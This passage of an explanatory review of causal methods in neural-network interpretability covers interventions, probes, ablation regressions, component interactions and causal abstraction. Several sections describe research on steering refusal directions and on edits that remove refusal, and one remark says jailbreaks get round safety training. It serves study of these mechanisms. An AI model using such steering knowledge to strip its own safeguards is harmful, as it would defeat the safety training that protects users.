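An intervention rules out that explanation by comparing *p*(**y** | *do*(**h** := **h̃**)) with *p*(**y**), where **h̃** is a value the researcher chose. If the refusal rate changes, something downstream of this layer depends on **h**. The result covers only the prompts and replacement values in the experiment, so it may not hold for new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a network's safety training. The result also doesn't show what the network bases its refusals on. *Refusal Reads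 Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) treats that as a separate question from how easily an edit can remove refusal.

The counterfactual question is what change to **h** would have produced a refusal on **x**₀, a single prompt on which a jailbreak succeeded. Investigators ask this kind of question after an incident, and an average over a thousand other prompts doesn't answer it.

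### Rerunning the same prompt

Although a researcher can rerun a network on the same case with one thing changed, as no doctor can with a patient, Joshi and colleagues argue that many claims that sound counterfactual are really claims about interventions. In another of their examples, a network completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and they ask what it would have output if layer 5 had held the activation it has for "The Colosseum is in". To answer this, they say, a researcher must infer from the observed run which hidden factors shaped it, change the activation, and run the network forward with those hidden factors unchanged. They argue that an ordinary interchange intervention performs only the second step.

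This seems too strict for some cases. Bareinboim and colleagues note that someone who knows a system's mechanisms can compute any causal answer directly, and a network's weights provide that knowledge at the level of individual activations. If the network always outputs its most probable word, there are no hidden factors to infer once we have the prompt and the weights. We can then answer the question by rerunning the network once with the Colosseum activation.

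Language models usually choose words partly at random, though, and then the caution is justified. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, separate the fixed part of the choice from the random part. The network gives each word *w* a score *ℓ*(*w*), adds a random number *U*(*w*) drawn from a particular bell-like distribution, and outputs the word with the highest total:

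next word = the *w* with the largest *ℓ*(*w*) + *U*(*w*)

Suppose only two words are possible, with scores of 2.0 for "Paris" and 1.0 for "Rome", and the intervention changes the scores to 1.2 and 1.5. The effect of the intervention is to lower the probability of "Paris" from 73% to 43%. Its effect on one particular answer depends on the random numbers added to the scores for that answer. If they were 0.1 for "Paris" and 0.5 for "Rome", the totals change from 2.1 and 1.5 to 1.3 and 2.0, so the answer would have been "Rome" instead of "Paris". If they were 0.9 and 0.1, the totals change from 2.9 and 1.1 to 2.1 and 1.6, so the answer would still have been "Paris".

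Rerunning the network with fresh random numbers mixes these cases together. Ravfogel and colleagues instead infer random numbers consistent with the text the network produced, and reuse them after the intervention. In GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b, they found that interventions meant to change only gender also altered unrelated parts of the text. Their results depend on an assumption about how the random numbers determine each word, because other ways of choosing words can give the same probabilities but different counterfactuals.

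Knowing the weights is also little help when the counterfactual is about a concept, as in "If the network had taken this request to be harmless, it would have complied." The network has no labelled variable for whether it takes a request to be harmless, so a researcher first has to propose which activations represent this and test that proposal separately.

### Claims that go beyond their evidence

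Joshi and colleagues apply the levels to three popular methods. One is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set and rebuilds the activations from them. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and the use of few features. Success shows that these features describe the activations compactly, which is a finding about association. Different sets of features can score about equally well. For example, one set might have separate features for speech and music where another blends the two. Success therefore doesn't show that the features are the network's own unique set of concepts, though researchers often treat them that way.

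Researchers then often have a language model write a short description of each feature and check whether the description predicts when the feature is active on new text. A good score shows that the description separates texts that activate the feature from texts that don't, but not that the feature affects the output or represents the concept described. Joshi and colleagues cite work in which descriptions scored well even on random structure.

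Circuit discovery provides better causal evidence because it usually includes an intervention. If ablating a circuit changes the behaviour on the tested prompts, the circuit has a causal effect on those prompts. But the usual wording, "the circuit for this behaviour", also implies that no other circuit could produce the behaviour, which the ablation doesn't show. A successful interchange intervention also doesn't show that the network needs the component being changed. In the sound classifier described earlier, intervening on any one of three modules was enough to change the answer.

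Joshi and colleagues estimated how common such gaps are by having the language model Claude Opus 4.5 grade 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, with some human checking. The wording of 53.5% of the claims could suggest a higher level than the method supported. The gap was two levels in 12.4% of the claims, typically because a paper reported a probe's success by saying that the network "encodes" something.

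The percentage is rough. When seven language models graded the same claims under identical instructions, the share with a gap ranged from 34% to 66%. Joshi and colleagues classify "encodes" as counterfactual language in their grading instructions but as associational language in their checklist for researchers. They also place interchange interventions at the intervention level in the instructions but at the counterfactual level in the checklist. Since even people who wrote a guide to these terms classify them inconsistently, readers can't infer much from the verb in an abstract and need to know what the researcher changed and measured.

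### A part that matters and the role it plays

An intervention at the right level can still leave much unexplained. Hu and colleagues separate several questions that are easily confused in a single experiment, including whether the network uses the information that an activation contains. They cite research on human vision in which an object's category could be read from activity across much of the visual system, but only part of that activity predicted how people categorised the object. To find out whether a network uses information, a researcher has to remove or alter it and see whether later computations change as expected.

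What the part does is a separate question. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) provides some of the best evidence for keeping it separate. In LLaMA2-7B, a language model from Meta, Sun, Chen and colleagues found up to four activations in a hidden layer that were far larger than the rest. The largest was about 2,000, while the median was about 0.2. Setting these four to zero raised the network's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 5.47 to infinity. Its average accuracy on five sets of questions fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did not harm performance.

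The four activations clearly matter, but two quite different roles fit this result. They might carry information about the text that later layers need. Or they might supply a constant that later layers rely on whatever the text is, as a table relies on its legs. To separate these, write each activation as

*h* = *m* + *v*

where *m* is its average over many texts and *v* is the part that varies from text to text. Setting *h* to zero removes both. Setting it to its average removes only *v*, so that should do serious damage if the activations carry information about the text and almost none if they supply a constant. Sun and colleagues ran this experiment too. Perplexity stayed at 5.47 and accuracy was 68.94%, so the activations act as constants. Someone who had tried only the average would have concluded that they were useless, and someone who had tried only zero might have gone looking for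 the vital information inside them.

The result doesn't hold for every network, so the claim that "massive activations are indispensable" is true only of some. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, found the same pattern in LLaMA-3.2-3B, where setting the activations to zero raised perplexity on one collection of texts from 7.26 to about 18,441, while setting them to their average left it at 7.26. In Falcon-2-11B, setting them to zero raised perplexity only from 4.91 to 5.28.

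Steering experiments on refusal give a second case. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) describes two directions in activation space. Steering a harmless request along either one makes the network refuse it, so refusal alone doesn't distinguish them. The researchers then added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the network to answer "No" or "Certainly". Steering along one direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", as if the network now classified the request as harmful. Steering along the other generally left the answer at "No", so that direction seems to produce the words of a refusal without changing how the network classifies the request.

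The timing of an effect can also mislead. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing a brain region immediately disrupted the birds' song, but birds with permanent damage to the same region soon recovered. The sudden loss had disturbed other circuits that depended on the region's activity, much as an ablation can disturb a network's later layers.

Even a correct list of roles doesn't show how they depend on one another. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with mice that had to remember which movement to make after a delay. Neurons on both sides of the brain were active during the delay. When the experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity was disrupted but quickly returned to normal. When they silenced both, activity had not recovered by the end of the delay. So each side can maintain the plan alone, and each can restore the other. If the experimenters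 had silenced one side and measured only the mouse's behaviour, they might have concluded that the side did nothing. The corresponding experiment in a neural network changes parts separately and together, and records the activations between them as well as the final output.

### Rewriting a loose claim

"Head 9.6 finds the indirect object" is a typical loose claim. It concerns the attention head numbered 6 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. Given "Mary gave a book to John. Mary gave a pencil to", the network should continue with "John". A testable version takes five decisions, which draw on the checklist by Joshi and colleagues:

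1. Name the component, including the position in the text. Here it is the output of head 9.6 at the last word of the prompt.
2. Name the intervention and the replacement value. The researcher might copy in the head's activation from the same prompt with the two names swapped.
3. Name the inputs, such as two-sentence English prompts of this form with common first names.
4. Name the outcome measure, and choose one on which rival roles would give different results.
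5. Compare the level of the claim with the level of the evidence. If the claim is higher, weaken the wording or run another experiment.

The outcome measure needs the most care. In the work on harmfulness, "refusal rate" meant the share of replies with stock phrases such as "Sorry" in one experiment and the share of "No" answers in another. A reader of the researchers' online summary objected that answering "No" is not a refusal, and the researchers agreed to clarify the term.

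Suppose one researcher thinks head 9.6 copies the recipient's name to the output, and another thinks it only makes names in general more likely. Ablating the head would lower the probability of "John" under both hypotheses, so that measure can't distinguish them. The score of "John" minus the score of "Mary" is more useful. If the head raises the scores of all names equally, neither ablating it nor swapping in its activation from the other prompt changes the difference. If it copies the recipient's name, both interventions shrink the difference, and the swap should also raise the score of "Mary".

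The loose claim then becomes: "In GPT-2 small, on prompts of this form, replacing the output of head 9.6 at the last word with its output on the name-swapped prompt lowers the score of the correct name relative to the other name, on average." This is a claim about an intervention, so an experiment can prove it wrong. A researcher who also wants to say that the head copies the recipient's name should predict that this replacement will raise the other name's score, and that using the head's output from a prompt with "pencil" changed to "ticket" will make almost no difference.

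## Fitting a model to observed behaviour and to intervention results

The regression *y* = 2·*h*₁ failed because its data came only from runs without interventions. A researcher can also fit a model to the results of interventions, and such a model can justify causal claims about components even if it doesn't describe an algorithm. How much to trust a fitted model therefore depends heavily on where its data came from.

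### Several subcircuits that compute XOR

"Which Circuit is it?", a 2026 series of posts that includes *Poking and Editing the Circuits*, describes an experiment small enough to check every candidate explanation. The experimenters trained a network with two hidden layers of two neurons each to compute XOR, a function of two inputs, each 0 or 1, that gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. They then listed every subcircuit, meaning every choice of which neurons and connections to keep, and ran each one on the four possible inputs. Picking a subcircuit this way is a kind of fitting because the candidates, though made of real parts of the network, are selected only by their outputs.

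Several subcircuits gave the right answer on all four inputs, and in many pairs of these, neither contained the other. The experimenters considered preferring the one with the fewest connections, but this didn't always identify a single subcircuit, because they found two with perfect scores and the same number of connections but different wiring.

Such ties are unsurprising because a network of this shape can compute XOR in different ways. One neuron in the first layer can respond to the sum of the inputs (0, 1 or 2), and two neurons in the second layer can test whether the sum exceeds 0.5 and whether it exceeds 1.5. Alternatively, two first-layer neurons can run those tests directly, and one second-layer neuron can combine the results. Both designs produce the same four outputs, but only the first has a neuron that represents the sum.

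To try to break the tie, the experimenters added random noise to the four original inputs. Every subcircuit then began to disagree with the full network, but the two best, numbered 34 and 44, were still hard to separate. On the input (0, 0), number 44 seemed to follow the full network's raw output more closely, but number 34 matched the network's final 0-or-1 answers more often. The experimenters also tried inputs far outside the training data, such as (0, 10) in place of (0, 1), for which the right answer is still 1, but these didn't separate the two subcircuits either.

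The network in this experiment had seen noisy inputs during training. The experimenters trained another network almost without noise, and its subcircuits ranked differently depending on the test. Subcircuit 44 performed better than subcircuit 47 under noise, but worse on far-away inputs. Some subcircuits computed XOR more reliably under noise than the full network did, which suggests that they describe the network poorly. Training without noise constrains a network only at the four XOR inputs, so subcircuits that agree there can differ widely elsewhere.

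The later post compares subcircuits 34 and 44 by intervention. When the experimenters set a shared neuron to a value within its normal range, subcircuit 34 matched the change in the full network's output slightly better than 44 did. Extreme values were less informative. Most subcircuits passed, probably because these neurons level off at high and low values, which leaves every subcircuit in the same flat region. The experimenters also changed neurons outside the subcircuit, which should have no effect if the subcircuit is the whole explanation. Normal values had little effect, but extreme values changed the behaviour, so both subcircuits failed that test. Subcircuit 34 did better on average across all four tests, but the experimenters considered the gap too small to decide between them.

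So the interventions did add some evidence beyond the outputs, though it was weak. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) searched systematically for rival explanations and confirmed that such ties are not limited to one network.

### Information that a probe can read

Probes are also trained on undisturbed runs, but they take the network's internal activations as input. A researcher labels many sentences, for instance by whether the subject is singular or plural, trains the probe to predict the label from a layer's activations, and tests it on new sentences. Even a very accurate probe may rely on information that later layers don't use.

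Suppose the small network has a third component, *h*₃ = *x*, that feeds into nothing. A probe on *h*₃ recovers the input perfectly, and 2*h*₃ predicts the output perfectly. A probe on *h*₁ does just as well. But when *x* = 3, setting *h*₃ to 0 leaves the output at 6, while setting *h*₁ to 0 reduces it to 3, so the accuracy of the probes is not enough to tell which component affects the output.

Researchers found the same gap in language networks. Hu and colleagues cite two studies from 2021 as the main evidence. Ravichander and colleagues showed that networks can encode linguistic properties that their training task does not require. Elazar and colleagues showed that a probe's accuracy need not correlate with how much the network's behaviour depends on the information. Their method, amnesic probing, adds an intervention to the probe by erasing the property from the activations, letting the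 rest of the network run, and measuring how much the network's behaviour changes.

For a linear probe with weights *w*, one round of erasure replaces the activation *h* with

*h*′ = *h* − ((*w*·*h*) / (*w*·*w*)) *w*

This removes the part of *h* that lies along *w*, so *w*·*h*′ = 0 and the probe can no longer detect the property. For example, if *h* = (3, 4) and *w* = (1, 0), then *h*′ = (0, 4). Another probe may still detect the property in *h*′, so the researcher trains a new one and repeats the step until linear probes do no better than guessing. A large change in behaviour then suggests that the network was using the erased directions. It is weaker evidence that the network was using the property itself, because those directions may also carry other information. Erasing the same number of random directions gives a useful comparison.

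A successful probe also doesn't show that the information is located in the components that look most relevant. Hu and colleagues describe recordings from the prefrontal cortex in which researchers could still read the details of a task from the remaining cells after excluding those that individually responded to those details. In artificial networks, how selectively a neuron responds to one category is sometimes a poor guide to its importance for the task. But other experiments found neurons with a recognisable meaning, and manipulating them changed the network's behaviour. A network may use the information that a probe can read, but researchers have to test for readability and use separately.

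Later work with probes has relied on this distinction. A monitor such as those on Gemini only has to recognise a dangerous request, so it can rely equally well on information the network never uses. To find out what the network does with the separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, researchers also steered along each one. The same caution applies to transcoders, which learn to predict a layer's output from its input using only a few active features at a time.

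### Fitting a model to random ablations

Shah and colleagues turned the problem round by making interventions the training data. They define a component model as any function that takes a list of which components are on and which are off and estimates the network's output on a given input. Their own version, COAR (component attribution via regression), is the regression on random ablations described in the first section. Its weights minimise the squared error over all trials:

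Σₖ (*b* + Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢₖ − *m*ₖ)²

Here *m*ₖ is the margin in trial *k*, and *s*ᵢₖ records whether component *i* was on (1) or off (0).

In the original small network with *x* = 3, the four possible trials give outputs of 6 (both components on), 3 (only *h*₁ on), 3 (only *h*₂ on) and 0 (both off). The best fit is *b* = 0, *w*₁ = 3 and *w*₂ = 3, with no error. Random ablation separates the effects of the two components, which undisturbed runs could not do.

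The fitted model still predicts only what happens on one input when given components are off. It has no term for the input, so if *x* changes to 5, the weights change to 5 and 5, and the experimenter has to run the ablations again. COAR likewise needs a separate set of weights for each image or text. The model also can't represent copying in an activation from another run, because it treats each component as either on or off.

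On that question it does fairly well. Shah and colleagues tested each model on random subsets that it had not seen and correlated its estimates with the true outputs:

| Network and task | Components | Share ablated | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, small images | 2,306 | 10% | 0.74 |
| ResNet-50, photographs | 22,720 | 5% | 0.65 |
| GPT-2, children's stories | 64,512 | 2.5% | 0.85 |
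| Phi-2, yes-or-no questions | 55,552 | 2.5% | 0.66 |

A correlation of 0.65 means that the estimates account for about 42% of the variation in the outputs, and 0.85 means about 72%. That is impressive for a simple sum over tens of thousands of interacting parts, but it leaves a good deal unexplained. The estimates also become less accurate as the test ablations become less like the training ones. For the ResNet-18, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.70 when Shah and colleagues switched off 12.5% of the filters instead of 10%, and to 0.68 when they switched off 15%.

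The estimates were good enough to guide changes to a network. Shah and colleagues deliberately made an image classifier flawed by adding a blue square to half of the aeroplane pictures in its training data. Adding the square to test pictures then cut accuracy from 89% to 37%. They fitted component models to ten pairs of pictures, with and without the square, and looked for filters whose estimated effect differed most between the two. Switching off 25 of them raised accuracy on the pictures with the square to 84% and changed accuracy on normal pictures by no more than one percentage point. In another network, switching off 8 of 22,720 filters cut accuracy on chain-link fences from 66% to 20%, with almost no effect on the other classes.

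This looks like the opposite of what happened with fact editing, where causal tracing hardly predicted which edits would work. A likely reason is that Shah and colleagues fitted their model to ablations and then used it to choose an ablation, whereas causal tracing restores activations and the engineers who relied on it changed weights. The ablation result supports the causal claim that switching off the 25 filters removes most of the blue square's effect on this network. It does not show whether those filters detect the square, pass the signal along or turn it into the answer "aeroplane".

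### Components that cover for one another

In a weighted sum, each component contributes the same amount whatever the other components are doing. Suppose a network's output is 0 with every component off, rises by 4 if at least one of components A and B is on, and rises by 2 if component C is on. A and B are then redundant. The table compares the true output with two simple models. The first adds up the effects of switching off each component alone. The second is a regression fitted to all eight combinations, which gives *b* = 1 and a weight of 2 for each component.

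| Switched off | True output | Adding single effects | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| A | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| A and B | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 4 | 1 |

Adding single effects misses the redundancy and predicts that removing both A and B has no effect. The regression does better on that row, but it is off by exactly 1 on every combination and predicts that removing A alone lowers the output by 2, when it has no effect. Its estimates still have a correlation of 0.87 with the true outputs. A fitted model can therefore correlate highly with the outputs over random ablations and be wrong about one component.

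The regression's weight for A also depends on how the experimenter samples. A matters only when B is off, so if each component is off with probability *p*, independently of the others, A's weight is 4*p*. That is 2 when *p* is 0.5 and 0.4 when *p* is 0.1, so A's contribution has no single value. Shah and colleagues saw something similar in a real network, where weights fitted with 5% of the filters off better predicted small ablations, and weights fitted with 10% off better predicted large ones.

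The missing piece is the interaction between two components, which is the effect of removing both minus the sum of the effects of removing each:

*J* = effect(A and B) − effect(A) − effect(B)

For the redundant pair, *J* = 4 − 0 − 0 = 4. For *h*₁ and *h*₂ in the small network, *J* is 0 because their effects add. *J* is negative for a pair that works only when both members are on, because removing either one removes the pair's whole contribution. If that contribution were 4, *J* would be 4 − 4 − 4 = −4.

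Large interactions occur in one of the most studied circuits in the field. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) examined the 26 attention heads that earlier researchers had identified as GPT-2 small's circuit for the name-completion task. They replaced the heads' outputs with those from prompts in which no name repeats, and measured how far the correct name's lead over the wrong one fell. Replacing the 26 heads lowered the lead by 4.75 on average, while replacing all 144 heads in the network lowered it by only 3.68. Replacing just the 26 heads had the larger effect on 860 of 1,000 prompts.

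The other 118 heads help when the circuit is intact, since replacing them alone lowers the lead by 1.44. Once the circuit has been replaced, they push the model towards the wrong name, and replacing them as well raises the lead by 1.08. The interaction between the two groups is −2.52, which is larger in magnitude than the 118 heads' own effect, so the contribution of those heads can only be stated for a given state of the circuit.

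Interactions also affect experiments on a single head, because the head interacts with the rest of the network. A researcher can put a head's altered output into a normal run and measure how much performance drops, or put its normal output into an altered run and measure how much performance recovers. The two changes would be equal in size if the head's effect added to everything else. Restoring the normal output of head 9.9, which copies the correct name to the output, raised performance in the altered run by 2.575, but removing it from the normal run lowered performance by only 0.294. The head ranks first among all heads on restoration and twelfth on removal.

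By contrast, nine heads that detect a repeated name, or pass on information about it, all rank in the top 26 when removed from a normal run. Only one of them ranks that high when restored alone, because their signal helps only if later heads are also working normally. The two rankings have a correlation of 0.51 across all of GPT-2 small's heads, but only 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium, so either test alone would miss important heads.

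Vaidyanathan and colleagues also show when the problem is small. They prove that the size of the interaction is at most the product of how far the change of prompt moves the component, how far it moves the rest of the network, and how sharply the later computation curves. When two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the rankings had a correlation of 0.996. Using similar prompts makes the numbers agree, but it can hide heads that matter only through interactions. Researchers often test their tools on networks compiled from written programs, which are unusually easy cases. Of 129 such networks, 99 had practically no interaction anywhere, so a method that works on them may still fail on trained networks.

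### Interventions that nobody ran

Measuring each component separately, even exactly, can fail to show how the components are connected. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives an example with three components. A may affect C through B, or A may affect C directly while B receives A's output and strengthens or cancels its signal. Overwriting whole components one at a time gives the same results in both cases. The researcher can distinguish them by changing only what A sends to C while leaving what it sends to B unchanged.

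Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, work out how much such experiments miss. In the small network with *x* fixed at 3, compare the true model with a rival:

*y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂  
*y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂ + (*h*₁ − 3)(*h*₂ − 3)

The extra term is zero whenever either component has its usual value of 3, so the two models give the same output in every experiment that changes only one component. If the researcher sets both components to 0, the true output is 0 but the rival model predicts 9.

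More components leave more room for such rivals. If a researcher considers any polynomial of degree three or less in the components' activations, it has 10 coefficients for two components and 56 for five. If changing one component changes the others linearly or not at all, each series of single-component experiments can determine only a cubic in one variable, which has four coefficients. All the series share the undisturbed run, so *k* components give at most 1 + 3*k* independent constraints. That is 7 out of 10 for two components, which leaves 30% undetermined, and 16 out of 56 for five, which leaves 71%. Repeating the same experiments adds no independent constraints. Connections in a real transformer are not perfectly linear, and in the 185 runs that Kadu and colleagues analysed, single-component experiments constrained every direction to some extent. But in 171 of those runs, the interaction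 term was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when both components changed together.

The cure is to run the missing combinations. Kadu and colleagues did this in the name-completion circuit for two groups of heads. One group copies the correct name to the output, and the other steers the copying heads away from the repeated name. Let *Y*(*u*, *v*) be the correct name's lead when a steering head has output *u* and a copying head has output *v*, with 0 standing for each head's usual output. Then

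*T* = *Y*(*u*, *v*) − *Y*(*u*, 0) − *Y*(0, *v*) + *Y*(0, 0)

is zero if the copying head has the same effect whatever the steering head does. It is the interaction *J* with the opposite sign. In a typical run, *T* was only 2.62% of the copying head's usual effect, although single combinations could reach about 17%. A repeat on 24 new prompts, with limits set in advance, also found small values. Kadu and colleagues still call the finding exploratory, because numerical noise prevented a clear comparison with heads outside the circuit.

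That seems hard to reconcile with the large interactions that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found in the same network, but the two experiments measure different things. Kadu and colleagues fixed the copying head's output by hand, which blocks the main route by which a steering head is supposed to influence it. Their result shows that the two outputs combine almost additively once both are set, but not how strongly the steering head changes the copying head's output.

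They also tried to predict *T* without running the missing combinations, by fitting a cubic model to the single-component experiments. Its typical error was 7.45, compared with 0.010 for predicting that *T* is zero. On joint interventions in general, its *R*² was −439, where 1 is a perfect score and 0 is the score for always guessing the average. A model without interaction terms, fitted to the same data, scored 0.70. The cubic model included interaction terms, but the single-component data barely constrained them, so their fitted values were wildly inaccurate.

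### A model trained on ablations of pairs

If single ablations leave too much uncertain, researchers can also ablate some pairs of components and train a model to predict the results for the rest. Testing every pair soon requires a lot of compute, because 24 components already form 276 pairs and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of components. In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, Tomaszewski (2026) proposes that a network should intervene on its own parts, learn to predict the consequences and use the predictions to decide what to change. In his main tests, the predictor is a separate program built from many small decision trees, so the network "experiments on itself" only in the sense that the data come from its own ablations.

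Tomaszewski built artificial networks of 24 components whose roles he knew. Some components were essential, some formed redundant pairs, and others formed complementary pairs that worked only together. He gave the predictor the results of all 24 single ablations and of a growing number of random pair ablations, but not the roles. He tested it on pairs he had not yet ablated. As the number of training pairs rose from 4 to 56, its average error fell from 0.0335 to 0.0148, and the correlation between its ranking of the pairs and the true ranking rose from 0.63 to 0.88.

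In a related experiment, Tomaszewski chose the training pairs by features such as similar activations. The predictor got the sign of the interaction right for 58 of 60 redundant pairs (96.7%), but for only 18.3% of complementary pairs. He leaves the reason for the difference open.

Over all the unseen pairs in that experiment, simply adding the two single effects was more accurate than the learned predictor, with an average error of 0.004 against 0.027, because most pairs hardly interacted. On a small set chosen to include strong interactions, addition was less accurate, with an error of 0.054 against 0.028 for the learned predictor. But a predictor trained on single ablations alone had an error of 0.021 on that set, so the learned predictor's advantage over addition there cannot come from the pair data.

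The same pattern appeared when Tomaszewski used the predictions to choose which of six pairs would do the least harm if switched off. He scored each choice from 0 for the best available pair to 1 for the worst. The learned predictor averaged 0.26 and simple addition 0.29, a difference that could be due to chance, while random choice averaged 0.38. The predictor did better than addition where redundancy mattered (0.01 against 0.33) and worse on ordinary choices (0.21 against 0.01). A more flexible model is therefore useful when components interact, but researchers have to test whether they do.

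### Changing the data while keeping the form

Several of these experiments separate the effect of a model's data from the effect of its form. Shah and colleagues compared COAR, which is fitted to ablations of random subsets of components, with a method that ablates each component alone. Both methods give each component one number and add the numbers up. On the ResNet-50, the sum's correlation with the true outputs was 0.65 for COAR and 0.34 for single ablations. COAR's larger number of trials does not explain the gap, because it still did better when Shah and colleagues cut its trials from 100,000 to 20,000. Single ablations take 22,720 trials, one for each filter.

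In a more drastic comparison, Tomaszewski kept the same learning method and measured effects but shuffled which effect belonged to which pair of components. The average error rose from 0.014 to 0.074. The predictor's success had depended on linking each intervention to its own effect, and no choice of model could make up for losing that link.

The model's form also matters, because a weighted sum cannot represent redundancy even when it is fitted to data from every possible ablation, as the example with A, B and C shows. Adding a term for A and B together would make that model exact. But the same kind of addition ruined the cubic model of Kadu and colleagues, whose data contained almost no information about joint changes. An interaction term is useful only if the experimenter has changed the components together.

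The source of the data therefore matters at least as much as the form of the model, and is the better place to start when judging a fitted model. If the data come only from undisturbed runs, the model can support predictions about similar runs, but it cannot by itself support a claim that a component causes anything. If the data come from random ablations, the model can support claims about the average effect of such ablations on the inputs tested, and anyone can check its accuracy on new subsets. A claim about one particular component, or about a different kind of intervention, needs its own experiment.

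## Mapping a proposed algorithm onto the network and testing it

A regression on ablations gives each component a number but doesn't describe a procedure for getting from the input to the answer. Researchers who want such a procedure can write down an algorithm and then look for its variables in the network, a strategy that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* calls "what-then-where". Alternatively, they can find the important components first and then work out what each one does. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, call these the top-down and bottom-up approaches.

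### Two orders that should agree

Causal abstraction is an account of what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. Suppose a researcher has a rule for translating activations into values of the algorithm's variables. She can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or she can translate the intervention, apply it to the algorithm and run that. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if both procedures give the same result for every intervention the translation covers.

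Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, state this as an equation. In slightly simpler notation, it is

*τ*(run(*N*, *i*)) = run(*A*, *ω*(*i*))

Here *N* is the network, *A* is the algorithm, and *i* is an intervention, which includes the choice of input. The alignment map *τ* translates activations into values of variables, and *ω* translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm.

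The faulty model *y* = 2·*h*₁ fails this condition because copying in *h*₁ from another run gave 8 in the network but 10 in the model.

The translation usually discards detail. Geiger and colleagues show that it can ignore some activations, group several into one variable, and treat many numerical values as one. They built a small network by hand to decide whether two pairs of shapes either both match or both don't. Four neurons in the first layer stand for "the first pair matches", four others stand for "the second pair matches", and the translation ignores the later layers. With three shapes and four positions there are 81 inputs, so a swap of one variable has 81² = 6,561 combinations of inputs, and a swap of both has 81³ = 531,441. The two orders agree on all of them. A language model has too many combinations to run, so researchers test a sample and report how often the orders agree.

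An explanation fitted only to a network's outputs can't be tested this way, because it doesn't describe the network's internal workings. LIME, a popular method of this kind, fits a simple model to a network's outputs on inputs close to a given one. Two networks that behave the same therefore get the same LIME explanation, even if they work differently inside.

### The price-range question

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, use a task that is easy to work through by hand. The prompt gives a lower bound, an upper bound and the price of an item, which they call the query, and asks whether the price lies between the bounds. The proposed algorithm has two intermediate variables:

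*L* = (query is above the lower bound)  
*U* = (query is below the upper bound)  
answer = yes if *L* and *U* are both true, otherwise no

In an example with bounds of 5 and 10, the base input, which the researcher will alter, has a query of 7, so *L* and *U* are both true and the answer is yes. The source input, which supplies the replacement, has a query of 12, so *L* is true, *U* is false and the answer is no. Replacing the base's *U* with the source's leaves *L* true but makes *U* false, so the algorithm answers no. If some part of the network's activation represents *U*, copying that part from the source run into the base run should therefore change the network's answer from yes to no.

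A success on this pair would be weak evidence. The source run's own answer is no, so a part of the network that stored the finished answer would produce the same change. Other pairs separate the two hypotheses:

| Base query | Source query | Answers without a swap | Prediction if the part stands for *U* | Prediction if it stores the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 12 | yes, no | no | no |
| 7 | 3 | yes, no | yes | no |
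| 3 | 7 | no, yes | no | yes |
| 12 | 3 | no, no | yes | no |

The combination of queries 12 and 3 is especially useful because both ordinary runs answer no, but the algorithm predicts yes after the swap. It predicts yes because 12 is above the lower bound and 3 is below the upper bound.

Huang and colleagues observed, however, that the network might answer no as soon as *L* is false, without checking the upper bound. If so, the run on 3 contains no value of *U* to copy, and a swap from that run could fail even though the network uses *U* whenever *L* is true. The pair with base 3 and source 7 avoids this problem. A failed swap can therefore mean that the algorithm needs an extra step rather than that it is entirely wrong.

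### Finding the directions for a variable

A variable need not have neurons of its own. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give the example of a network with two neurons that computes whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, are both 1:

*h*₁ = 0.94*x*₁ − 0.34*x*₂  
*h*₂ = 0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂  
answer = true if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is above 1.8

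The network is correct on all four inputs. Suppose a researcher proposes that *h*₁ stands for the first input, and copies *h*₁ from the run on (1, 1) into the run on (0, 1). The neurons' values are then 0.60 and 0.94, which sum to 1.54, so the network outputs false, but the algorithm predicts true. The proposal fails because each neuron mixes the two inputs.

The network still represents the first input along a tilted direction, since the weighted sum 0.94*h*₁ + 0.34*h*₂ equals *x*₁, apart from rounding. If the researcher copies only the value along that direction, the base activation changes from (−0.34, 0.94) to (0.60, 1.28). This is the activation for (1, 1), and the network answers true as predicted.

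In this example the right direction follows from the weights. For a large network, Geiger and colleagues search for it with a method called distributed alignment search. The researcher chooses a layer, a position in the text and a number of directions. The method then performs swaps of the form

*r*_new = (*I* − *Q*ᵀ*Q*) *r*_base + *Q*ᵀ*Q* *r*_source

Here *r*_base and *r*_source are the activations at that place in the two runs, *I* is the identity matrix, and the rows of *Q* are perpendicular unit vectors. Multiplying an activation by *Q*ᵀ*Q* keeps only the part along those vectors, so the formula takes that part from the source and the rest from the base.

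At first *Q* is arbitrary and the swaps mostly have the wrong effect. For each pair of inputs, the algorithm supplies the answer that the network should give after the swap. The loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network assigns to that answer. Gradient descent works out how a small change to each number in *Q* would affect the loss, adjusts all the numbers slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. The network's weights and the algorithm stay fixed throughout. The score is the interchange intervention accuracy over *N* swaps:

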